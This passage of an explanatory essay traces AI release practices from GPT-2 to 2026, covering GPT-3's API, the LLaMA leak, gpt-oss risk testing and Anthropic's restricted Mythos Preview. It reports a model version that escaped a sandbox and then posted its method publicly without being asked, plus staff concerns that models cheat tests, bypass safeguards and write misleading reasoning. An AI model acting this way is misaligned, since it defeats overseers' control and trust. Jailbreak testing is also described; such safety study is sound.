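GPT-2's ability came from both its scale and its training text, so withholding the weights offered only partial protection. By the earlier estimate from DeepMind's formula, a group with better text could have matched the 1.5B model with a model half its size. Better text would therefore have reduced, but not eliminated, the training cost that OpenAI was relying on to slow others down.

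## How later models were released

Staged release by size did not become common after GPT-2. According to The Decoder, the industry chose to secure its models before releasing them. Developers tested a model for dangerous uses, trained it to refuse harmful requests and published the test results at launch. Many gave customers access to the full model at once but kept the weights private.

### GPT-3 behind a controlled service

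OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and began offering the model in June through a programming interface, or API. A customer's program sent a prompt to OpenAI's computers and got text back. OpenAI kept the weights private and made applicants join a waiting list, which it dropped in November 2021.

When OpenAI released GPT-3, it had better evidence about how credible generated text was than it had in February 2019. In an experiment in the GPT-3 paper, people who judged whether short news articles came from the largest model or from a human were right about 52% of the time, close to guessing. Safety was only one of OpenAI's three reasons for offering the model through an API, which let it cut off a customer who misused the model. OpenAI also wanted income to pay for research, and it said few organisations could run such a large model themselves.

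This arrangement, called structured access, had no planned end. OpenAI had nothing to sell in 2019, but a company that sells access to a model gives away its product if it publishes the weights. Solaiman notes that the first version of the API only answered prompts. Such services can also limit how much each customer uses. An API may also reveal more than its owner intends. The research group EleutherAI worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models on offer by running standard tests through the API.

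A public model of GPT-3's size took about two years to appear. In July 2022, BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, released the weights of BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters.

### Two leaks

The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, when its developer, Stability AI, was about to publish them, so the company lost little more than control over the release date.

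Meta lost more control over LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, which it announced in February 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights, and those Meta approved had to agree not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan. Meta had reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests, so the leak gave the public a small model that could compete with one OpenAI offered only as a service.

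Solaiman had warned that vetting people before they download a model is unreliable, because researchers share files with colleagues without the developer seeing. OpenAI had shared GPT-2 with only a few partners, whereas Meta approved many more people to use its first Llama model. In July 2023 Meta let the public download Llama 2 under a licence with some conditions.

### OpenAI's return to open weights

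On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language models with public weights since GPT-2. The two models had about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, and the licence let anyone alter them. In July, Sam Altman had postponed the release to allow more safety tests, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were public.

In its main test, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible. It first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. It then trained one version, which had access to a web browser, on biological tasks relevant to making a weapon, and another on hacking contests that involve breaking into practice systems.

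Neither version did as well as o3, which OpenAI offered only as a service and rated below its threshold for high risk in both fields. The altered gpt-oss was slightly better at biology than other public models but was not a major advance overall. OpenAI concluded that publishing the weights would add little risk.

This was the right test for a public model, because anyone with the weights can remove any safeguard. The Middlebury researchers had done something similar with GPT-2, but they measured the vocabulary of its propaganda, while OpenAI measured whether gpt-oss could complete dangerous tasks. The result still depended on how much effort OpenAI's own team put in. OpenAI also used other recent open models as the baseline, and small increases from one release to the next can add up.

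### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, 11 outside partners got access at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and allowed them to use the model only for defensive security work.

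The reason was the model's skill at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. One flaw it found, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it, The Decoder reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives results from several tests:

- On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions, Mythos Preview succeeded 83% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, managed 67%.
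- On 35 hacking puzzles from a collection called Cybench, it solved every one in all ten attempts, so the test could no longer measure its limits.
- In a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, it was the first model to reach the end.

Anthropic also had the models attack the web browser Firefox. Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times, according to The Decoder. These results overstate the danger to Firefox users, because Anthropic had switched off some of the browser's defences for the test and nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed.

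Outside testers also found limits. The simulated networks had no active defences, and the model failed on a separate simulation of industrial control equipment. It also could not find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running programs safely. The testers thought the model could attack small company networks with weak security, and said it might have done better with a larger token budget.

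Anthropic's written safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, according to a footnote in the system card. Anthropic therefore used its own judgement, as OpenAI had in 2019, but it had far more evidence for its decision.

### Claude Fable 5 and its safeguards

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasts this with the company's position in April, when it considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

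Anthropic had used the time to build new classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests for signs of misuse. When one detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, so they also caught harmless requests, including most questions about biology and chemistry. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

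Vetted security organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic also began keeping all customers' traffic with both models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

The classifiers had to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch people before they used them widely.

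### The US government's order

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad, but it also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

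Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible jailbreak that would let people use Fable 5 to find software flaws. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026).

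Customers were without the models for 19 days. OpenAI alone had decided who got access to GPT-2 and when. In 2026 a government could reverse a release that the developer considered safe, but outsiders had even less evidence to judge that decision than OpenAI had given them in 2019.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that limited releases and export controls concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies, and may divert money and attention from repairing vulnerable computer systems. This objection is strongest against long restrictions. A short one can give the owners of those systems time to repair them, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing.

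Anthropic kept its two levels of access after the order ended. In September it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in fields such as security and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### Models that may never be released

By late 2026, some developers' staff doubted that safeguards would be enough for the next models. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

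The sources gave two main reasons. First, training rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at passing them by cheating, which can include bypassing safeguards. Second, researchers had monitored models by reading the reasoning they wrote out before answering, but the newest models wrote out less of it, and what they wrote was sometimes misleading. The sources were anonymous and the article includes no test results, so outsiders cannot judge how dangerous these models are.

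Keeping such a model inside the company would not remove the danger. Mythos Preview can run programs and use the internet, whereas the full GPT-2 could only produce text when prompted, and that text had no effect until somebody used it. When a tester told an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a sandbox and send a message, it did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

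On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until its misuse classifiers improved. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause therefore has no fixed end date. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

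A separate measure delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one, so its own researchers will have to wait to use the model fully. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

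Like OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic hopes to set an example. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way this could work, in which recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and those companies then take more interest in these practices. Restraint can also be good publicity, as OpenAI's critics suspected in 2019. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though the rise alone does not show why investors bought them.

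### How these releases differ from GPT-2's

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by size, using each smaller model to judge the risk of the next, whereas Anthropic staged access to Mythos Preview by user. Staging by user provides better evidence because partners work with the model whose release is in question, and small models had been an imperfect guide to large ones. It also gives more power to the developer, who can choose who benefits first. A student could download the 124M GPT-2 on the first day, but nobody outside the selected organisations could use any version of Mythos Preview.

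Anthropic also had stronger evidence of danger when it announced Mythos Preview than OpenAI had when it announced GPT-2. OpenAI began with a list of misuses it could imagine and gathered most of its evidence during the delay, whereas Anthropic already had test results. Those results measured the model's ability, so they do not show how many attacks criminals would carry out.

Attacks on software are easier to test than persuasive text. Testers can see whether an attack gains control of a computer, but researchers who survey readers can measure whether they believe a story without learning whether it would change an election. Software flaws can also be fixed, unlike convincing fake text. Responsible disclosure therefore suits Mythos Preview much better than it suited GPT-2, especially since many of the organisations with early access maintain the software the model can attack.

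In 2026, imitators had less to work from than they had with GPT-2. They had used the GPT-2 paper as a guide and published an equivalent after 27 weeks, but Anthropic's system card describes Mythos Preview's training data only in general terms. Competitors can still copy a model's abilities without its weights by training their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic had already found large-scale attempts to do this, and Fable 5's classifiers are also meant to detect them. Anthropic still warned that similar capabilities would soon be more widely available, as quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

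### Was GPT-2 a false alarm that discredits later warnings?

Coverage of Mythos Preview revived the view that GPT-2 had been a false alarm. The Decoder recalled that the industry had scoffed at the warnings in 2019 and that the feared harms had not occurred by the time OpenAI released the full model. On this view, a developer that calls its model dangerous is repeating an old publicity trick.

The Decoder itself rejects that conclusion, because Anthropic had concrete findings and OpenAI did not. Willison, an independent software developer, agreed that such a warning is a great way to create excitement about a model, but expected the caution was justified this time.

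A past false alarm is a reason to be sceptical of the next warning, but test results can outweigh it. Suppose a reader would have given a developer's warning a 50% chance of being right before GPT-2, and gives it only 20% afterwards. A test then produces a result that is ten times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is harmless. This multiplies the odds by ten, so an estimate of 50% rises to 91% (odds of 1:1 become 10:1) and an estimate of 20% rises to 71% (1:4 becomes 10:4). The result should count for less if the developer ran the test itself and chose what to publish.

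Independent results therefore matter more than the comparison with 2019. The UK's AI Security Institute ran Mythos Preview through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The law firm CMS reports in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that the model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, and was the only model to have finished the attack.

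A better objection is that Mythos Preview may have added little to what people could already use. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, points out that the ability to find serious flaws was not new, since Anthropic had already reported finding more than 500 with Opus 4.6, some of them decades old. On CyberGym, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%. The objection is fair for finding flaws but weaker for exploiting them, because Opus 4.6 had almost always failed to exploit flaws in Firefox, while Mythos Preview often succeeded.
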